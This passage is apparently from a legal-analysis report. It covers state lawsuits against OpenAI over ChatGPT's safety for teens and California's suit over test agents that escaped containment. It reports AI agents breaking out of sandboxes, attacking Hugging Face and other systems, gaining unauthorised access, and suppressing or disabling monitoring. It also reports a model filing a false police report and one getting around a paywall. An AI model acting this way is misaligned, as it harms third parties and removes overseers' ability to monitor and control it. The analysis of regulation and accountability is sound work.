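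All eight states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices, according to *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026). Arkansas also wants damages and refunds for users. It wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves until the company shows that they will act in line with human values.

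Those last two requests will be hard to win. Judges usually fit an order to the violation, and the usual remedy for false advertising is to correct the advertisement or make the product match it. An order must also tell a company clearly what it has to do. There is no agreed test for whether a model acts in line with human values, so OpenAI could not know when it had complied.

### OpenAI's reply

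OpenAI says it has built stronger protections for young people than many of its competitors have. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stricter limits on subjects such as suicide and sex. It also says that under-18s need a parent's permission, that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

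These figures reasonably counter any claim that ChatGPT harms most teenagers, but they provide little information about the small number who talk to it for hours, who are the users the states worry about most. A teenager who mostly uses ChatGPT for homework may also turn to it in a crisis.

The new teenage version matters more because, as Fortune notes, all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August. Later improvements do not excuse earlier false statements, but they can make an order to redesign ChatGPT look unnecessary. The states reply that nobody has shown the current version to be any safer. They have some support from Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families. In October it said some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did.

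### Why the states chose consumer-protection law

Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act applies even if a false claim did not mislead or harm anyone, and Iowa and Kansas have similar rules. Parents who sue over a child's suicide must prove that ChatGPT's replies helped cause it, and OpenAI can point to depression, bullying or earlier attempts. A state suing over an advertisement avoids that dispute over causation.

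The child's chat log is still useful to the state, but one bad conversation does not make a general claim of safety false. The state would need to show that such replies were common enough to undermine the claim, or that OpenAI knew of a serious risk and did not disclose it. The best evidence for that is OpenAI's test results and internal messages, which the states can demand now that they have sued.

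Many of these statutes also allow penalties for a first offence, unlike the FTC's usual powers. Claims about advertising largely avoid the Section 230 and free-speech defences. Florida relies on similar law for several counts, but its product-liability claims face those defences.

Proving that ChatGPT's design is unfair is harder, because the states generally have to show actual or likely injury, though evidence about vulnerable users as a group could be enough. OpenAI would probably answer that people can avoid the harm by closing the app or changing its settings. That is a fair point about most adults, but a much weaker one about a 13-year-old or someone ChatGPT has already convinced of a delusion.

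### Vague promises and published warnings

Courts do not treat every boast as a factual claim. A car maker can call its cars "the best on the road" because no reasonable buyer takes that as a measurable fact. OpenAI will probably argue that "trustworthy and reliable" is the same kind of boast. A judge might agree if the phrase stood alone, but might not if it appeared beside specific claims about medical answers or safety testing.

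The age ratings are a better target for the states, because a parent could reasonably take "12+" to mean that the app is suitable for a 12-year-old. The pledge on computing power is precise enough to be false, but a broken promise is not normally deceptive if the company originally meant to keep it, and few parents choose a chatbot by how its maker allocates computing power. OpenAI's nonprofit origins are an even weaker basis, since a nonprofit foundation does govern the group.

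OpenAI can also point to its warnings. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI (2023) argued that the journalist had misused the software "over OpenAI's repeated warnings", and in 2025 the trial court ruled for the company, partly because of those warnings.

That ruling helps OpenAI less than it may seem, because it was about defamation and the journalist quickly realised that the answer was false. In consumer-protection cases, courts consider the overall impression a company's advertising leaves on ordinary people. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had posted small cheques to consumers and businesses, with fine print saying that cashing one signed the recipient up for a paid internet service. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print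 was true. Arizona's statute lets judges use the FTC's interpretations as a guide, so this reasoning could influence them.

A warning therefore helps OpenAI most if it is prominent and describes the danger the state complains about. The general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may defeat a claim about poor tax advice, but it is unlikely to defeat one about self-harm.

### How the penalty could be $200,000 or $6 billion

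Arkansas is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, so the total depends mostly on what the court counts as a violation. To illustrate with two invented numbers, suppose OpenAI made 20 false statements about safety and 600,000 of Arkansas's roughly 3.1 million people use ChatGPT. The maximum penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted each statement as a violation and $6 billion if it counted each user.

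| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 20 | $200,000 |
| Each user | 600,000 | $6 billion |
| Each statement, for each user | 12 million | $120 billion |

The per-user total is 30,000 times the per-statement total for the same conduct. The lower sum would be negligible for OpenAI. The highest would exceed any penalty an American court has ever upheld against a company, in a suit by a state with less than 1% of the country's population.

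Arkansas wants another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. If the state proved 30,000 such violations, it could ask for $300 million more. But it would have to prove actual harm, which the basic deception claim does not require.

Arkansas courts have faced the question of how to count violations before. In 2012, a judge there ordered Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, to pay about $1.2 billion over its marketing of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal. Most of the total came from a Medicaid fraud statute, under which the judge counted 238,874 prescriptions at $5,000 each. Under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which Arkansas is now using against OpenAI, the judge counted 4,569 copies of a misleading letter to doctors at $2,500 each, or $11.4 million. Two years later, the state's Supreme Court threw out both penalties without settling how to count violations.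 It found that the Medicaid statute did not cover drug makers and that the jury had seen inadmissible evidence.

Courts can limit the total penalties in several ways. The $10,000 is a maximum, so a judge can count many violations and impose a small penalty for each. The US Constitution also forbids penalties that are grossly out of proportion to the offence. The Supreme Court applied that principle to an Arkansas statute as early as 1919. Appeals courts can also reduce an award, as South Carolina's Supreme Court did when it cut a $327 million penalty over Risperdal to $124 million, partly because the state had sued too late over some of the violations.

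A company's ability to pay can also affect the penalty. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, says in its headline that bankruptcy is "now in the picture" for OpenAI. That would be possible only if several courts counted violations by user and also set penalties close to the maximum, which seems unlikely. Judges commonly consider how deliberate the deception was and how much harm it did when setting penalties, so the deaths could affect how much OpenAI pays even though the states do not have to prove them to win.

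### What the states won from Meta

Reports on the October suits cite two large sums from different cases in the Meta litigation. In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, most of them in a joint federal case and the rest in their own courts. They accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of misleading the public about the risks. New Mexico sued separately that December.

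The $942 million comes from New Mexico's case against Meta alone, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. In March 2026, a jury there imposed $375 million in civil penalties after finding that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. A judge ordered another $567 million in relief in August. New Mexico caps civil penalties at $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. That is far more than the number of statements Meta's executives could have made, which shows that a count based on the number of people affected can succeed at trial.

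Meta may pay up to $18 billion under the settlement it reached in August 2026, which ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. Chat GPT Is Eating the World puts the settlement at $16.7 billion. The two figures may reflect different ways of counting conditional payments. Both are negotiated amounts, and no court has decided that the states' losses were that large. Meta also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures.

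Much of this also applies to OpenAI. In both disputes, the states compare the company's public assurances with what its staff knew, and say that it designed its product to hold children's attention. Iowa has used the same theory against TikTok, which it accuses of lying to parents about how often children see inappropriate videos. In January 2026 a court allowed that case to continue, according to the Iowa Attorney General.

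States have an easier case against a chatbot than against a social network in two respects. Meta could argue that other people had posted the harmful material, and in October 2024 a federal judge held that Section 230 barred some of the states' claims about the design of its platforms. That argument is weaker for OpenAI because ChatGPT writes its own replies. A chat log also records exactly what ChatGPT told a user, whereas it is hard to reconstruct what a teenager saw on Instagram over several years.

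The states' account of OpenAI's motives is less convincing. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it profits directly when teenagers stay longer. OpenAI has relied mainly on subscriptions and business customers, and a subscriber who chats longer costs it more to serve without paying more. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which makes its business more like Meta's, but many of the conversations in the complaints took place before that.

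ChatGPT's benefits are also broader, and its answers are more like speech than an endless feed or an autoplay setting is. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that OpenAI will raise the First Amendment, as Meta did, and argue that the people harmed were in crisis before they used ChatGPT. Neither argument would fully rebut a false-advertising claim, but both could narrow the design claims.

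Meta settled almost three years after the first suits, when it was already on trial, had lost to New Mexico, and faced nearly every state at once. Eight states have less bargaining power, and OpenAI could fight them one at a time. That would become riskier if the New York-led investigation produced dozens more suits.

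## California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tests models internally, whereas the other states' suits mainly concern what ChatGPT told its users. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its precautions and says its testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and the warning signs before it, but says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major developer faces. No ruling on the claims had appeared by early December.

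### The attack and the warnings before it

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. About 1,200 agents had used a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions, according to the complaint as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

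Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in mid-July. It knew that an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose model was running it. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had used several of its models, including one not yet released, and that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for a test. Developers run such tests to find out what a model could do without its safeguards. OpenAI said the agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for a solution to the problem they had been set.

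Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. In July the company said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The state says OpenAI now claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both versions could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed something odd without realising that it involved another company. The difference matters because the state accuses OpenAI of exaggerating how closely it watched its tests.

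OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, and it concluded that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the breach. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) also describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

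These admissions are probably the state's best evidence. California courts generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI can still argue that seeing agents leave a test environment in May was not enough for it to predict that hundreds of them would attack an outside company in July. The strength of that defence depends on what the agents did in May and which managers knew about it.

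### More than 80 losses of control

The state says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a loss-of-control incident, agents act outside the limits their developer set, and the developer fails to stop them in time. According to the state, OpenAI's agents have also attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. In one incident they gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself.

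The number 80 does not show how serious the incidents were. Some allegedly involved access to personal information (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*), while others may have been minor. In the reply Boone quotes, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri neither disputes nor explains the figure. A judge will want a list with dates, causes and consequences, which is roughly what the state says OpenAI has refused to provide.

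Bonta also argues that the danger is growing. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both disclosures suggest that better monitoring alone may not solve the problem. But OpenAI published these unfavourable findings itself, which makes it harder for the state to argue that the company conceals its risks.

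OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some factual support. Four nonprofit groups filed a private suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX AI companies four days before California sued. Besides OpenAI's incidents, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes two involving Anthropic's models. In one, a model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, and in the other, a model got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

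A company generally cannot escape liability by showing that its competitors did the same thing, but industry practice may affect what a court considers reasonable. If no developer can reliably contain its agents, OpenAI can argue that it met the standard of the time. The state can reply that a developer who cannot contain its agents should not test them where they can reach the internet. Bonta's decision to begin with OpenAI is easy to defend because OpenAI's agents carried out the largest known attack.

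### What the state calls misleading

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as The Criterion AI notes. The state has to prove only one of the three.

Under the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law, the state can generally sue over a business practice that breaks another law, such as a safety, privacy or criminal statute. Computer-hacking laws could be hard to use here because California's main hacking offences require someone to act knowingly. No OpenAI employee is known to have intended the attack or been aware of it while it was happening, and a court may not treat an agent's behaviour as the company's knowledge. The state would have an easier time with a statute that does not require intent, such as its public nuisance law.

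California courts have used several tests for the "unfair" branch, and a common one weighs the harm a practice causes against the company's reasons for it. OpenAI has a good reason to test dangerous abilities before releasing a model, but a much weaker one to let a test continue after agents have escaped from it. The state's case is therefore stronger if it concentrates on OpenAI's response to the May warnings.

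A practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if OpenAI did not intend to deceive anyone. The state contrasts what OpenAI told the public with what it says actually happened:

| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
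| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later |
| Its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, could stop models from breaking out and causing harm | Agents reached the public internet and attacked other organisations |
| Its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on severe risks, called for continuous, robust monitoring | It never put such a system in place |

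The third assurance is the easiest to test because it concerns whether the sandboxes contained the models, but its wording also matters. If a model escapes, a promise that sandboxes would contain every model is false, but a statement that OpenAI used sandboxes to reduce risk may still be true. OpenAI could say that the Preparedness Framework described a goal and that readers knew safety methods were still developing.

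OpenAI may also argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of how its maker runs experiments. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is a useful precedent for the state. Nike had publicly defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and a Californian sued, saying the statements were false. California's Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, which the state may regulate, even though they were about how Nike made its shoes and not the shoes themselves. Customers may also have a more practical reason to care about OpenAI's test security, because the company has disclosed that its agents posted some ChatGPT users' images on other websites.

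The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business the foundation controls. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the judge instead counted misleading statements or the people who received them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic-mesh implants, after the trial judge counted individual communications, such as brochures, as violations.

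Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its allegedly risky practices. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because an unreleased model earns little or nothing directly, and a later product's success may be due to many tests that went safely. The injunction the state is seeking could therefore matter more than the money. A judge will probably decide whether to grant it without a jury, since California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that companies have no right to a jury trial when the government seeks penalties and an injunction under this law.

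### Why the state calls the testing a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly to include anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have caused or helped to create it.

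The state must first identify a right that the public shares. It argues that people and organisations that rely on connected computers should not have to pay for defences against OpenAI's unsafe experiments. In effect, it claims a public right to use computer networks without interference from OpenAI's agents. Bonta also told reporters that such agents could hack the power grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

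OpenAI could raise the serious objection that a break-in at a private company like Hugging Face is normally a private wrong, for which the company itself can sue. Many people use Hugging Face, but a shop's customers do not acquire a public right when someone burgles it. People also already pay for protection against criminals, so the state would have to show that OpenAI's testing adds substantially to the existing danger.

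The other incidents help the state answer this. Attacks on a library of code, a public information website and a government health database affect different communities, so together they look more like a danger to internet users in general. They also help show that the danger is continuing. This matters because a nuisance claim of this kind asks a judge to end a harmful condition, and the attack on Hugging Face was already over in July. If OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times and is building more capable ones, it is reasonable to fear another attack.

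The state would still need evidence that another attack is likely under OpenAI's current safeguards. If nearly all the incidents took place before the company changed its testing, the number 80 would be much less persuasive. The state would have a far stronger case if agents had kept escaping in October and November.

The judge would decide whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing its seriousness against the value of OpenAI's testing. Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks has public value, since otherwise the developer might release it without knowing that it can. But OpenAI could get most of that benefit from a properly isolated test, so the judge should compare the insecure test with a secure one rather than with no test at all.

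### Lead paint, opioids and climate change

American governments have used public nuisance against several industries when other laws seemed inadequate, and courts have disagreed sharply about how far it extends.

| Ruling | Defendants | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State v. Lead Industries Association* (Rhode Island, 2008) | Lead-paint makers | Overturned a jury verdict for the state | The makers had not interfered with a public right and no longer controlled the paint |
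| *People v. ConAgra* (California, 2017) | Lead-paint makers | Upheld liability | They had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing of the danger |
| *State v. Johnson & Johnson* (Oklahoma, 2021) | Opioid maker | Overturned a $465 million judgment | Nuisance law did not cover the making and selling of a lawful product |
| *San Francisco v. Purdue Pharma* (federal court, 2022) | Walgreens, a pharmacy chain | Found liability | It had filled suspicious opioid prescriptions without proper checks |
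| *City of New York v. Chevron* (federal appeals court, 2021) | Oil companies | Dismissed the case | State law could not govern harm from worldwide emissions |
| *Honolulu v. Sunoco* (Hawaii, 2023) | Oil companies | Let the case proceed | The claims concerned deceptive marketing, not the regulation of emissions |

Most of the defendants that won had sold a lawful product and no longer controlled it. The Rhode Island court objected that paint makers could not remove a hazard from houses they did not own. The Oklahoma court worried that a manufacturer could become liable indefinitely for how people used its products. Neither objection fits OpenAI's tests well, because the company owned the models, chose the task, reduced the safeguards and ran the computers. No customer misused the models, and OpenAI could have stopped the tests.

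In that respect, California's claim is more like an old-fashioned nuisance case, such as one over a quarry whose blasting throws rocks onto the road, than like the modern cases about products. Florida is also asking a court to end a public nuisance, but its Attorney General relies mainly on ChatGPT's effects on its users. The product cases therefore threaten Florida's claim more than California's.

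The climate rulings matter less here because OpenAI has admitted that its own agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas it is hard to trace one town's flood to one oil company when billions of people and companies contribute to global warming. A California court also has a strong claim to regulate OpenAI's conduct because the company has its headquarters in San Francisco, while greenhouse gas emissions come from all over the world.

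*ConAgra* is the most helpful precedent for Bonta because it comes from a California appeals court. The companies were liable because they had promoted a use of lead paint that they knew was hazardous, and OpenAI's report about the warnings in May could help prove similar knowledge. California also has better evidence of control than there was in the paint case, but its evidence of widespread harm is much weaker. In *ConAgra*, lead in the walls of an enormous number of homes was still poisoning children, whereas California is asking the court to recognise a nuisance that consists mostly of a risk.

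California's courts do not always accept such claims. In 2021 an Orange County judge ruled for four opioid makers after a trial because the local governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. In the *Firearm Cases* (2005), a California appeals court rejected nuisance claims against gun makers for lack of evidence connecting their sales practices to crime. The connection between conduct and harm is plain in the Hugging Face attack, but for some of the other incidents the state may have to show what went wrong in a test and whom it affected.

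The state has a reasonable answer to the objections that defeated many earlier nuisance cases, but this one could still fail because a public nuisance must interfere with a public right. No American appeals court is known to have decided whether poor control of AI agents can be a public nuisance. Bonta may not need to win the nuisance claim, because the Unfair Competition Law also allows a judge to order changes.

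### What a court could order a laboratory to do

Abatement means removing the nuisance. In the lead-paint case, the trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and making them safe. The appeals court limited the fund to older houses, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, 19 years after the case began. A laboratory has no paint to scrape off, so abatement would mostly mean changing how it works. An order could require OpenAI to:

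- keep risky tests on computers with no route to the public internet;
- have people on duty who can stop a test at once, and rules on when they must do so;
- store logs where the agents cannot alter them;
- warn affected organisations and the state within a fixed time;
- pay an independent expert to inspect its safeguards and report to the judge.

A judge could forbid otherwise legal conduct if that were necessary to end the nuisance. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), California's Supreme Court upheld an injunction that barred gang members from appearing together in public in a four-block neighbourhood, although standing together was not a crime. By the same reasoning, a judge might suspend a type of test until OpenAI could contain it.

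Such orders have practical problems. Safeguards that work on today's models may not work on next year's models, and a judge cannot rewrite an order every few weeks. An independent expert could update the details, but few people know enough to do this, and many of them work for AI companies. If the order made safety testing slow and expensive while leaving OpenAI free to train models, the company might test less, which could make the public less safe.

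OpenAI will probably argue that it is already making the necessary changes. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of the attack published in August, includes plans for stronger security and monitoring. Pusateri says the company has since strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Mills reports that on the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

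Voluntary measures can be temporary, however. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, according to the complaint as reported by Headwaters Wire. Six days may have been enough to make the necessary repairs, but nobody outside the company could insist on a longer pause. A court order would let the state enforce the outside monitoring that OpenAI has promised, even if the company's priorities changed.

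### The dispute over subpoenas

Bonta's office was formally investigating OpenAI by early September and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of an inquiry into incidents resulting from the company's operations and models. The state says it wanted detailed information about every incident OpenAI knew of.

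California says OpenAI gave it "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and general descriptions of selected incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and of failing "to substantially comply". If that description is accurate, OpenAI handed over what it had already told other people and withheld its internal records.

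OpenAI's public response does not directly address the allegation about internal records. Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information, and he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published.

The state's version is still open to question. California sued only 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and companies often spend longer than that negotiating what a broad demand covers. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some redactions, since details of a successful cyberattack could help criminals and the records may identify victims. But those concerns usually justify withholding information from the public more than from an investigator, and a judge can order both sides to keep documents confidential.

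The state could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena before suing. Filing suit gave it a claimant's broader rights to evidence, but it now has to prove its claims, and it admits that it does not know the full extent of the violations. The judge may have to decide what OpenAI must hand over long before ruling on whether its testing is a nuisance.

### Why investigators depend on OpenAI's records

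OpenAI's computers hold most of the evidence of what instructions the agents received, what they did before leaving the test environment, which alerts they triggered and who saw those alerts. An investigator can test ChatGPT by opening an account, posing as a teenager and recording the replies, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with an unreleased model in a private test.

Victims have only some of the evidence about an attack. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still could not tell whose model had attacked it. An organisation with less expertise might never notice an intrusion, or might blame ordinary criminals. The state can therefore learn of some incidents only if OpenAI reports them.

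Other attorneys general have the same problem. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about the "July 2026 Intrusion" and defined that event partly by reference to the company's own blog post. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of states demanding more openness. Its attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, although the agents were in an internal test. The mistake matters because whether a model was released or only tested internally determines which promises and laws are relevant.

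OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigate the attack and publish a report. The report is a better check than a company blog post, but METR depended on OpenAI for access and, unlike a court, cannot compel testimony.

If agents can disable monitoring, as OpenAI reported in October, even complete access to the company's logs might leave gaps in the record of some incidents. Investigators would then have to compare the company's records with those of its victims and internet providers. This gives the state another reason to want logs that agents cannot alter. Early access also matters, because organisations routinely delete old records.

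### The 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta also has power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. California's attorney general is responsible for enforcing the requirement that a charity's assets serve its charitable purposes. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* relies on a series of California rulings, going back to *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967), to argue that OpenAI failed to protect its nonprofit's assets.

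OpenAI had planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control to raise money more easily. By January 2025 Bonta was investigating how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the charity, as The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported. That spring he declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company but continued his own inquiry. In May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

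The attorneys general of California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, accepted a revised plan in October 2025. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors;
- on safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not investors' returns;
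- the Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including a halt to a model's release;
- the Foundation had to add another director from outside the company's board within a year.

California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". OpenAI also promised to stay in California, which has made it easier for him to sue.

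Critics consider the agreement too weak. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board, about six weeks before the deadline for the additional director. After his appointment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the deal, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its purpose. A coalition has urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project.

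The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, so the suit apparently does not rest directly on this agreement or on SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI safety. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta does not appear to have publicly explained why he chose these grounds.

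The agreement's terms suggest one reason. They mainly govern who makes decisions about safety and which interests those people may consider. The safety committee's best-known power is to stop a release, but the July attack came from a test. To show a breach, the state would probably need records proving that directors put profit first or kept the committee from doing its job. Bonta says OpenAI has withheld internal records of this kind, so he may return to the agreement if he obtains them through the suit.

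SB 53 may also have been a poor fit because it focuses on catastrophic risks and relies mainly on penalties, while Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

Charity law could eventually give Bonta a stronger remedy than either ground in the suit, since a court can remove directors who seriously neglect a charity's purposes. But it also makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets. The OpenAI Foundation is one of the two defendants, and any penalty it pays would come from those assets.

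## Laws written for frontier developers, and who can enforce them

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. As of 6 December 2026, no public body is known to have fined or sued a company under any of them. New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the state relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI. The EU has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic and is reportedly preparing formal investigations. The Trump administration wants to displace the state laws.

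### Who must do what

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable dangers that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

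Large developers must also publish a report with each new model. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to CalMatters. Employees who report dangers can sue a company that retaliates against them, Latham & Watkins notes.

New York's RAISE Act was tougher as first drafted, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was too vague and agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting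 incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. Large developers must tell the office who owns them and help pay for it (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*).

Illinois followed the same model with SB 315 and added a yearly audit by an independent firm, starting in 2028. A developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives 2028 as the start of the framework duty too, but other law firms give that date only for the audits.

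The EU AI Act covers more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. SB 53 defines frontier models by computing power alone, so it can exclude a dangerous model that a company has trained efficiently.

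| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk |
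| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on models and incidents | As in California, plus an ownership statement | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Document models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report incidents |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new state office | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
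| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

### Which incidents a developer has to report

The American deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which the laws define narrowly. Under the RAISE Act, a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's wording is the same. OpenAI's agents are not known to have physically injured anyone when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

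Another category might cover that attack. It applies when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count, but that exclusion may not apply here because OpenAI was testing its agents on a technical problem. California would still have to show that the agents deceived the company and did not simply get out unnoticed. The state could therefore struggle to prove that OpenAI had to report the attack, which is the largest known of its kind.

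The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported the attack to California. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, although officials may share them with legislators, the governor and the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year, according to ZwillGen. In Europe, OpenAI notified the authorities of the attack under the AI Act, according to reporting linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

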